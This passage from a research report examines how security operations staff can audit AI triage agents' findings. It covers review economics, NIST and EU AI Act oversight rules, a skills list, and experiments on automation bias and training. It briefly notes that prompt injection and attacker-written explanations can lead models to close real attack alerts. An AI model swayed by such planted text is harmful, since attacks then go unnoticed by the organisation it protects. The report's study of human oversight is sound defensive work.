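Reviewers also raise false alarms. At the control group's rate, someone who checked 71 closed cases would wrongly suspect about 24 of them, so the SOC would need to check the suspected cases again before counting any as missed attacks. Similarly, Stanislaw and Todorov recount that after differing criteria turned out to explain some of the disagreements between radiologists, the radiologists were told to examine every image with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. In a SOC, the second check should also bring in new evidence.

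A SOC needs a random sample of closures to estimate how many attacks the agent misses. If it checks only suspicious closures, it may find more attacks per hour, but it can't use the result to estimate the rate of missed attacks across all closures. It makes sense to do both kinds of check and keep the counts separate.

### When a check is worth its time

A check is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. For a case the AI has called benign, that means

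*p* × *H* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *F* × *k*

Here *L* is the loss avoided by catching an attack at this point, *t* is the cost of the review, and *k* is the cost of following up a false alarm. This condition is for deciding whether to do the review at all, unlike Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold, which is for deciding whether to escalate an alert.

In the 1,000-email example, *p* is 0.05. Aware participants spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email. If each false alarm takes a colleague ten minutes, reviewing the benign verdicts is worthwhile when catching an attack saves more than about two hours of staff time or its equivalent. Hiding the verdict takes longer and raises more false alarms than the ordinary review, but it also catches 12 more attacks. The extra work is worthwhile if each attack caught saves more than about three hours.

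The result depends heavily on *p*. In Bono's sample of real reports, about 12% were malicious, compared with 20% in the example. With the same agent, the 881 benign verdicts would include 24 attacks, and the break-even point for the ordinary review would rise to about three and a half hours. If only one closed case in 10,000 were an attack, the break-even point would be nearly 1,000 hours. Few SOCs could justify reviewing every closed case at that rate, but they could check cases where *p* or *L* is unusually high, such as alerts closed after an empty search or alerts involving an administrator's account.

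*L* also shrinks with time. A reviewer who opens a phishing email ten minutes after the agent closed it may be able to warn the recipient, while one who opens it a week later may find that the attacker already has the password. The late check can still help the SOC estimate *p*, which it needs before applying the condition to anything else.

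## The skills staff need, according to frameworks, law and the error record

Employers need to know which skills help reviewers catch wrong findings, because a review that misses most of them is worth little. Governments have begun to list relevant skills in workforce frameworks, security guidance and law. These documents set out what officials expect of staff, but they don't test whether people with the listed skills catch more errors. The case for each skill rests mainly on the errors that researchers and practitioners have recorded, and whether training can build the skills is a separate question.

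### NIST's workforce framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the NICE Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity work that employers can use to write job descriptions and plan courses. It consists of short statements about tasks, knowledge and skills. A work role, such as Incident Response, includes all three kinds of statement. A competency area covers a subject that many jobs share and includes only knowledge and skill statements.

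The NICE Framework has a competency area for AI, called AI Security. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) announced the area's first statements, 70 on knowledge and 20 on skills. The area covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to gain their benefits and limit their risks. In June 2025, while the list was open for comment, NIST described the planned statements as "broad, basic" and expected that some work roles might also need changes.

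NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, the current version, dated 28 April 2026, adds a work role for supply-chain risk and statements on cryptography and secure software development, but no AI role. The existing role closest to a SOC analyst's is probably Defensive Cybersecurity, which has 205 statements according to a reference copy, the University of the Philippines' *NICE Framework v2.2.0*. A SOC that wants to describe the job of auditing AI findings would probably have to combine that role with the AI Security area.

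The AI Security list has 3.5 knowledge statements for every skill statement, compared with about 1.25 in the framework as a whole (693 to 556). These counts don't measure how much each statement matters, but an employer who built a course in the same proportions as the list would spend most of it on material that staff can recite.

NICE statements also leave the standard of performance to the employer. For example, "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness" doesn't specify how often the person has to be right. A similar statement about evaluating AI output would apply equally to an analyst who catches 54% of false benign verdicts and one who catches 83%. NIST removes statements it considers too broad, such as "Knowledge of industry standards and best practices", and more precise wording helps trainers choose what to teach, but employers still have to set a pass mark.

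The US Department of Defense has a separate workforce framework with specialised AI roles. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* lists skills that include explaining AI concepts, finding rare but serious risks in training data, and testing AI systems. These skills suit someone who evaluates a whole system before an organisation adopts it. An analyst judging one alert usually can't see the training data and has no time to test the model.

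### NIST's draft profile for AI

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve, and a profile applies the list to a particular subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile for AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and proposes a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 for each result.

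Their advice on AI-assisted defence comes much closer to auditing than the NICE summaries do. They recommend, as priority 1, training analysts to monitor agents and to check AI output for invented information, bias and signs of manipulation before acting on it. They also want organisations to update and repeat the training often because the systems change quickly. The rapid change in the reports sent to curl supports that advice.

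Megas and colleagues add several technical subjects for specialists. Adversarial machine learning covers attacks on the models themselves. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Model drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions change, and AI forensics means reconstructing what an AI system did.

Neither of these two training entries includes a pass mark. Other entries describe useful checks but leave important decisions to the organisation.

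| Recommendation for AI-assisted defence | Proposed priority | What the organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Check estimates of an incident's scope against ground truth, with human review | 1 | Who establishes the ground truth, and for which cases |
| Include human review when validating incident reports | 1 | What a reviewer has to open before approving a report |
| Share AI findings with their context and confidence scores | 2 | Whether the scores match outcomes, and whether staff can interpret them |
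| Flag AI misclassifications early and escalate them to analysts | 2 | Who looks for mistakes among cases the AI called harmless |
| Analyse operational feedback, such as a high rate of human overrides | 3 | What a very low rate means |

The last entry could mislead a manager who watches only for high override rates. A low rate may mean the AI is accurate or that analysts accept whatever it outputs. In the university SOC's records, analysts never overturned a benign verdict, which fits either explanation.

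The guidance on record-keeping has a similar gap. Megas and colleagues recommend logging what people asked an AI system and how it responded. But their only advice to defenders who use AI on recording the steps of an investigation is to follow standard practice. A SOC would therefore have to add its own requirement that tickets show where the analyst disagreed with the AI and why.

The profile is still a draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the profile's status as reviewing comments. The new name comes from the US administration's current use of "super intelligence" to mean AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The profile still covers ordinary machine-learning tools.

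NIST is also preparing guidance on what to do when an AI system causes an incident. MeriTalk reports that the agency may add a section on AI misuse and malfunction to its main incident-response guide, and that workshop participants warned that agents might fail faster than people can react. Megas and colleagues recommend that response plans include a way to disable a model's autonomy. Each shift therefore needs someone who has permission to stop the agent and knows how to do it, which is a separate skill from recognising a wrong finding.

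A further draft, from August 2026, covers using AI to assess an organisation's security programme. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, NIST advises that "qualified personnel" always review AI-generated content before an organisation uses it to make decisions, and that users validate the system's inputs, assumptions and outputs. This is sensible advice, but "qualified" could mean having a certificate, holding a job title or passing a test on wrong findings. Only the test would show whether the person can do the review.

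### AI that controls physical equipment

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps, power lines and factory machines. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is for organisations that run critical infrastructure, many of which have security staff who rarely work with industrial equipment.

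The risks that CISA and ASD's ACSC name include models of a physical process that drift over time and AI systems that bypass safety procedures. Both add to what a reviewer has to know. If a plant has replaced a pump since the model learned what normal readings look like, a finding of "normal" or "abnormal" may rest on an outdated comparison. The security logs alone may not reveal this, so the reviewer has to ask the people who run the plant.

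Recommended actions also need more care. Isolating an office laptop inconveniences one employee, but isolating a controller might stop a process that has to run continuously. An analyst who correctly confirms an attack could still cause harm by approving the standard response. Supplying local context here includes knowing which engineer to ask about the effects of taking a machine offline.

### The EU AI Act

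Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with those systems have sufficient AI literacy. The measures must account for people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and for the setting in which they use the system. The duty began to apply on 2 February 2025 and was not limited to high-risk systems, so it covered an ordinary alert-triage agent. The article sets no syllabus, number of hours or test.

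The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have replaced companies' duty under Article 4 with a task for the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. Parliament and the member states then negotiated the final law. A SOC that wants to cite Article 4 as the legal basis for its training should therefore check the amended text rather than rely on the 2024 wording or summaries of the proposal.

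Article 14 is more specific. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because an analyst who correctly disagrees with an agent can't help much if only a manager may reopen the case.

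But awareness of automation bias is a low standard. In the phishing trial, Bono told analysts how often the agent's verdicts were wrong, and they still missed 46% of the attacks it had called benign. An organisation could teach every analyst about automation bias and have them sign a form without finding out how they would respond when an agent wrongly calls an attack benign.

The high-risk duties also start later than the EU first planned. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

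Most ordinary security tools probably don't count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include sorting alerts or investigating suspicious emails. It does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but a recital (an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that monitors employees for signs of data theft could fall under the employment category if the employer also uses it to evaluate their behaviour at work. Most SOCs, however, have no legal duty to follow Article 14, though it is a useful description of good oversight.

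### Eight skills and a test for each

The recorded errors support a more concrete list of skills than the official documents provide. Each skill below has a proposed test with a result that an assessor can see. An analyst who passes a test when work is quiet may still skip the step it covers during a busy shift.

| Skill | An error that calls for it | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a claim to its source | An assistant took a file's fingerprint from a background link and reported the malware as found on the computer | The analyst opens the record behind each important claim and identifies one that belongs to another machine or case |
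| Spotting a source the AI never consulted | GPT-4.1 closed attack alerts after searches that returned nothing | From a report and a list of the SOC's logs, the analyst names the missing log most likely to change the verdict, then searches it |
| Supplying local context | Mythos listed behaviour that curl's documentation already covered | The analyst finds the owner, approved change or document that settles whether the activity is legitimate |
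| Reading confidence and base rates | A small model stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer | Given the agent's error rates and the share of alerts that are attacks, the analyst estimates how many benign verdicts hide an attack |
| Forming a view before reading the verdict | Analysts missed more attacks when they saw a false benign verdict | The analyst records a judgement and a reason before the software reveals the AI's answer |
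| Suspecting text an attacker could have written | Plausible innocent explanations led models to close attack alerts | The analyst marks what the suspect could have typed and confirms the explanation from another source |
| Investigating without the AI | An agent may be unavailable, or wrong in a way that only a fresh investigation reveals | With the AI switched off, the analyst resolves a common type of alert correctly in a reasonable time |
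| Escalating disagreement and recording why | Analysts deleted an assistant's statements of uncertainty when they filed tickets as benign | From the ticket alone, a colleague can name the disputed claim, the evidence against it and the person who decided |

Local context can mislead analysts as well as help them. A familiar explanation, such as a student's Cloudflare tunnel at the university SOC, may not apply to a particular alert. A fair test should therefore include a case in which the usual explanation is false. To pass, the analyst must check whether the explanation applies to this device and this user, rather than assume the alert is harmless because such alerts normally are.

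Reading base rates takes only arithmetic, but the results are often surprising. Suppose an agent catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. If 10 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, the agent flags nine of them along with about 500 harmless alerts, so fewer than one in 50 of its warnings is real. The roughly 9,500 alerts it marks as harmless include one attack.

If an attacker targets the organisation and the number of attacks rises to 100, the agent stays as accurate as before, but about one in 940 of its benign verdicts now misses an attack. An analyst who understands this will check more closed alerts during a campaign, even though the wording and confidence of the agent's reports haven't changed.

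Analysts who form their own view before seeing the AI's finding can catch more hidden attacks but also raise more false alarms. It makes sense to require all analysts to be able to work this way, but to use the method only on samples of closed cases and on alerts where a missed attack would be especially damaging.

Text written by an attacker is easy to overlook because it often looks like local context. A script called "payroll backup" or a user's note explaining an unusual sign-in may be genuine, but it isn't independent evidence if the suspect could have written it. The analyst can call the payroll team to ask whether the script is theirs, using a number from the company directory rather than one from the note.

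An analyst who rejected every finding would also do well on several of these tests, so assessors have to include correct findings and check that the analyst accepts them.

### Which roles need which skills

Everyone who acts on AI findings needs some of each skill, but not to the same level. In the table, a detection engineer writes and maintains the rules that raise alerts, and often the AI agent's settings.

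| Role | Skills to perform without help | Particular responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Junior analyst | Trace claims, recognise an empty or narrow search, investigate common alerts without AI | Escalate when an important claim fails, without having to prove an attack |
| Senior analyst | Find missing sources, question local assumptions, rejudge closed cases without seeing the verdict | Settle disagreements and explain the decision in the ticket |
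| Detection engineer | Compare confidence with outcomes, test how the agent handles attacker-written text, look for drift | Correct repeated faults, such as a search window that is too short |
| Manager | Use base rates and costs to decide which cases need review | Give staff enough time to check, and the authority to overrule or stop the agent |

Junior analysts who start with AI reports and learn manual investigation later would have no manual skill to fall back on in the meantime. Less experienced analysts caught more attacks than their seniors in the phishing trial, so a SOC should probably choose reviewers for a narrow and frequent task by their results on that task.

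Even managers who never audit findings can make audits impossible by allowing too little time. If a manager allows 30 seconds for the kind of email that took analysts in the phishing trial almost two minutes, even a well-trained analyst can do little more than read the AI's verdict and agree. Managers could be tested by asking them to set a review policy for a given workload and show that the available hours are enough to carry it out.

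In a small company, one person may hold all four roles. That person would still benefit from an outside colleague who occasionally rejudges closed cases.

### Machine-learning theory or security expertise

People disagree about how much machine learning an analyst has to know. SecureWorld's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Cybersecurity Careers*, a trade article, predicts that SOC analysts will need expertise in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Long and Magerko expected most users to manage without knowing how to program AI.

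There is a good case for teaching theory, because some errors look like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't know how the system works. An experienced investigator might give agreement among AIDA's three agents as much weight as agreement among three colleagues, even when all the agents had relied on the same inadequate search. Chain-of-Verification showed that a model's report of having verified its own answer can also be falsely reassuring. Experience mostly prepares analysts for familiar errors, but theory can prepare them for errors that nobody in their SOC has seen yet.

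The case for security expertise is that a general understanding of models is rarely enough to judge a particular alert. An analyst may know that language models can invent network addresses, but still has to search the logs to find out whether a particular address is invented. Curl's maintainers could reject most of the "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos analysis because they knew their own code and documentation. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment also linked knowledge of the task to higher sensitivity.

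The analysts in the phishing trial relied too much on the agent's benign verdicts even though they had security experience and knew its error rates, so neither kind of knowledge offers dependable protection.

Much of the dispute depends on where the errors leave traces. If most wrong findings conflict with the SOC's own records, analysts mainly need to know those records and have time to read them. If the errors come from searches the agent didn't run, or from several agents repeating one mistake, analysts also need to know how the agents work. The recorded errors include both kinds, but there is no reliable count of either in working SOCs.

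Analysts can learn a lot about the particular system they use without studying the mathematics of machine learning. They should be able to explain which logs the agent can search and over what period, which parts of a report a model wrote and which parts other software captured, what the confidence score measures, and whether anyone reviews a case after the agent closes it. Analysts can use these facts to decide where to start checking. The facts go out of date whenever the vendor or the detection engineer changes the system, so the SOC has to teach the current ones after each important update.

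Detection engineers need more machine-learning theory than analysts because they have to test the agent, interpret its error rates and recognise drift. On balance, the evidence favours teaching analysts facts about the system they use, followed by practice at investigating. A SOC could test this by giving one group of analysts several hours of theory and another the same amount of supervised investigation, then comparing how many wrong findings each group catches and how many correct ones it rejects.

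## Whether training helps people reject wrong advice

Training can reduce how often people follow wrong advice from a machine, but the experiments that show this took place outside security, mostly with students, and the reductions were partial. Some experiments measured whether trainees checked the machine's output more often, and others measured whether trainees stopped acting on it when it was wrong. More checking doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice, because a person can look at the right evidence and still accept the wrong answer.

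*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias occurs in novices and experts alike, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. These conclusions do not rule out training that reduces the bias without preventing it. A SOC would benefit from a course that halved the number of wrong findings its analysts accept.

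### Teaching people about automation bias

The most direct test of a lesson on automation bias used a flight simulator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told all the students beforehand that the aid was quite reliable but could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

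The aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. Before the flights, participants received one of three instructions.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check every directive, and here is how people come to over-rely on such aids and the two kinds of error that result | 2.59 | 43% |

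The third group made about a third fewer commission errors than the first. Two simpler remedies had no measurable effect. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but they followed as many wrong directives as the other half. Pairs also did no better than people working alone.

The result is probably weaker than Skitka reported. The paper gives an F statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. The published averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 3.8, if the groups were the same size. That is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), and participants given the bias lesson still made fewer errors than those given the ordinary instruction, by between 0.4 and 2.1 out of six. But the difference between the lesson and the plain order to check could be due to chance. The lesson included that order,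 so explaining the bias may not have added anything to it.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whichever instruction they received. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published account of the experiment, reports the same split between the two kinds of error.

Another experiment in Skitka's report helps explain why. Eighty students did similar tasks, half with the aid and half without. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The students could evidently see the events when they were looking, and having the aid gave them a reason to stop looking. A wrong directive draws attention to something a trained person can check. When the aid announces nothing, the person has to remember to check the gauges while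 busy with the joystick, and a lesson before the flight seems to help little with that. An analyst whose agent closes alerts automatically has much the same problem.

In that second experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a lesson should both describe the bias and make clear who is responsible for the decision.

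Skitka does not report how often the students who had the bias lesson ignored correct directives, so it is unclear whether the lesson made them better at telling right advice from wrong or less willing to follow any advice.

### Letting trainees meet the aid's failures

Everyone in the flight simulator knew the aid could fail, and most still followed several wrong directives. The analysts in the phishing trial also knew their agent's error rates. Being told about failures may be less effective than experiencing one.

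In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether training helps people reject wrong advice. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the system themselves by opening its tank levels, gas flows and recent history.

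The training was much longer than Skitka's. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for three 20-minute periods and then took a 100-minute test with it. All of them were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them after each period how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice.

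The test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Measure | Met missed faults in practice | Only heard that the aid might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

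The first two differences are statistically significant. The third row shows that after missing one fault in the test, the group that had only been warned did almost as well as the group that had met such faults in practice. The warned group therefore seems to have learned from a single failure what it had not learned from the warning.

The students in the second group could find out that the aid had failed, because a neglected fault pushed the simulated spacecraft into a critical state. Analysts rarely get such a clear signal, so a SOC can't assume that its staff will learn from its agent's real mistakes.

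The benefit didn't extend to wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants carried out the wrong repair that the aid recommended for the last fault. Seeing the aid miss faults made the students watch more closely when it reported nothing, but it didn't make them less willing to believe the aid's diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Trainees who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while it reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately, and that training should include failures of all the important ones. This suggests that in a SOC, practice with false malicious verdicts may do little to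 help analysts catch false benign ones, and practice with either may do little to make them look at what a filter has removed.

The same data show why checking and rejecting need separate measures. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked more on the earlier faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who carried out the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. A course that taught only which readings to open would not have helped them, because they needed to know what the readings should look like if the diagnosis were true.

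The groups were tiny. The 80% and 18% appear to represent about eight of ten people and two of eleven, and each participant faced only one wrong diagnosis. The result for missed faults is large enough to be credible despite this, but the finding of no difference for wrong diagnoses is much less certain. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, later varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They report that failures had the stronger effects, which fits the change in Bahner's second group after one missed fault.

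### Teaching people how a language model works

Courses in AI literacy usually explain how the systems work instead, in the hope that people who understand a model will judge its output better. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, note that researchers typically evaluate AI literacy tools by asking people to rate their own literacy. Chiang and Yin's 2022 study, an early exception, looked at how machine-learning lessons affect laypeople's reliance on models.

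Fan and colleagues also measured behaviour. Their analysis covered 274 US adults, recruited online and randomly assigned to a tutorial or a video about the history of AI. The tutorial took about 15 minutes, and participants played the part of a language model in training. They first predicted the next word in a text, then imitated example answers, and finally chose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. After each choice, they saw their score change and read a short explanation, for example of why models make things up.

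Afterwards, each participant talked to an AI agent that tried to influence them. One agent asked for a donation to a children's charity, another asked for money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels, featuring some more prominently than others.

People who had taken the tutorial rated their own literacy higher, at 55.2 versus 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. They were also less likely to be persuaded by the agent, with an odds ratio of 0.58, which would lower a persuasion rate of 50% to about 37%. This result is only narrowly statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96.

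The gain in literacy did not explain the change in behaviour, as Fan and colleagues found no link between how much literacy people reported and how hard they were to persuade. Trust in AI did not explain it either, because it fell by a similar amount in both groups. The tutorial contained examples of manipulation and of how models use emotional appeals, while the video covered AI history. Participants may therefore have learned to recognise persuasion, which requires no knowledge of how a model is trained.

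It is also hard to say that the tutorial improved people's judgement. Persuasion rates were lower in all three scenarios, including the legitimate charity and the hotel recommendations, which weren't wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build general resistance, but also see signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the agent without a cause. However, these comparisons leave out everyone who refused, and no real money changed hands. In signal detection terms, the main result looks more like a change of criterion (being harder to persuade overall) than a gain in sensitivity (being better at telling good appeals from bad ones).

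An analyst reading a triage report also faces a different problem from someone listening to a sales pitch, because the agent doesn't stand to gain from the outcome and its tone may not seem manipulative. The trial shows that 15 minutes of training can change how people respond to AI, but it doesn't show that they would notice when an agent wrongly labels a threat benign.

### Cadets compared with the public

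Military education involves much more training, though nobody has isolated its effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches all of them to work with AI tools.

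After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomized whether the advice was correct.

When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have seen the right answer for themselves, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of decisions, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice.

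Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, but say they can't prove it. The difference could also have other causes. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

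Cadets scored about twice as high as the public on a short quiz about AI, but that knowledge may not explain how they handled wrong advice. In the adjusted comparison, a person's overall background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If the cadets' education did protect them, it may have been through practice in observation or in making decisions under pressure.

The cadets also switched answers more often when they believed the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when they believed it was still being tested (4.6%). The public switched equally often in both cases. The cadets' habit is useful, since an analyst should rely more on an agent that the SOC has tested on similar alerts. It can also mislead, because an agent with a good test record can still give wrong advice.

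According to Kahn and colleagues, cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure is doubtful. The analysis was supposed to include only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 1,592 rounds for the public are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who kept their first answer because it was already correct. Without a reliable figure for rejected correct advice, it is unclear whether the cadets judged advice better or just changed their minds less.

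### Confidence and expertise

A little knowledge of AI could even make people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias in that study followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Reliance on AI was best calibrated among people with more knowledge and experience.

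A short course could leave staff at the overconfident stage. There is a hint of this in Fan and colleagues' study, where participants who took the tutorial rated themselves higher on choosing a tool to program an AI system, although the tutorial only asked them to pick answers from a list. Neither study followed people through a course to see whether they became overconfident and then trusted AI too much, so the danger is plausible but untested. It is a good reason to judge a course by what trainees do with wrong findings, and to be suspicious of their own ratings of what they have learned.

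Expertise in the task seems to protect people from wrong advice better than knowledge of AI does, but the evidence is mixed. Some earlier research found weaker automation bias when specialists did their usual work, but the professionals in the phishing trial missed many more attacks after a benign verdict. These findings may differ partly because people mean different things by expertise. Someone who quickly recognises the correct answer has less need of advice, but a person with ten years in security who finds a particular email ambiguous may need it as much as a novice would.

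*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes crowd workers who became good at one narrow task, judging whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. People working without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round of experiments and 82.7% of the time in a later round with the same pool of workers. This gain is larger than most deliberate interventions in this field have produced, though some of it may have come from weaker workers dropping out.

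A wrong verdict could still mislead the practised workers. In the later round, Jain and colleagues gave some of them an AI assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence on difficult sentences. These workers did worse than those who had no assistance.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If people accept wrong verdicts even after training, a SOC could stop showing them the verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the same fact-checking task. Their AI assistant broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Across all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time and outperformed individual people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better without it.

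The researchers focused on those 280 sentences because a sensible system would send them to a person. They split the workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output.

Only the version that showed the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. People who used it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who worked alone. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people with the evidence scored 64.0%, against 61.5% for those without help. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the evidence did harm.

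Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the assistant was right, to around 85%, but significantly lowered it when the assistant was wrong. On these sentences, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Confidence scores did not solve the problem. Presenting two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't help when the assistant was right.

This suggests that a SOC might hide the agent's verdict on alerts where the agent is often wrong or a missed attack would be very damaging. If the agent is right 99% of the time on a certain kind of alert, hiding its verdict gives up a benefit on nearly every case to avoid harm on a few. Jain and colleagues found that the best kind of assistance for the difficult sentences was not the best for the whole set.

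The remedy also has an important limit for investigations: the assistant still chose which evidence to show. Workers could search the web themselves and had time to do so, since they completed about 14 sentences an hour. Removing the verdict wouldn't help an analyst notice a source that the agent never opened, such as the sign-in records in the laptop case.

The benefit may not last, either. In the later round, with the practised workers, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy. It did no measurable harm, so a SOC would lose little by keeping it. But a test on new recruits would overestimate how much the display helps experienced staff. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best division of work between people and AI keeps changing as people improve.

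### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another option is to show the AI's answer only after the person has committed to their own. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca and others as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. The reasoning is that people often accept advice because thinking the case through takes more effort, and someone who has to answer first has already made that effort.

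People who decide before seeing AI advice can still be misled by it. Everyone in the West Point study identified the aircraft before receiving advice, and the public still switched to the wrong answer in nearly a fifth of the rounds where the AI was wrong. Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so the study can't show how many errors deciding first prevented. Deciding first probably gives little protection when the first answer is a guess, because the person has no reason to defend it.

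The quality of an analyst's first answer would depend on how much time they have and how well they can investigate without AI. Recording a reason would probably help more than recording only a verdict. An analyst who has written "the file's fingerprint doesn't match" can check that specific point against the agent's report, which they couldn't do if they had only clicked "malicious". The record also shows later how the analyst changed their answer after reading the AI's.

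Jain and colleagues cite studies in which explanations that present both sides, or that show each step of the AI's work, reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct advice.

### Which methods have the best support

The table ranks the methods by how directly experiments have tested them on wrong advice and how convincing the results are. The last column rates how much each test differed from work in a SOC. The table includes the 30-minute lesson on AI-generated images that Kamali and colleagues gave to intelligence analysts, whose sensitivity rose afterwards.

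| Rank | Method | Evidence | Distance from security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showing evidence without a verdict | Ten groups of crowd workers. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, but the benefit vanished with practice | Moderate. The workers checked AI-written claims against sources, but were not specialists |
| 2 | Teaching people about automation bias and ordering them to check | 144 students. They followed 43% of wrong directives instead of 64%, but missed as many unannounced events | Large. Reliable instruments on the same screen showed the right answer |
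| 3 | Meeting the aid's failures in practice | 23 students. They noticed the first missed fault far more often, but followed a wrong diagnosis as often as the others | Fairly large, though diagnosing faults resembles investigating alerts |
| 4 | Teaching the signs that separate right from wrong cases | 32 intelligence analysts, with no untrained group and no AI advice to reject | Fairly small in profession, larger in task |
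| 5 | Teaching how a language model works | 274 members of the public. They resisted persuasion, whether or not they had good reason to | Large |
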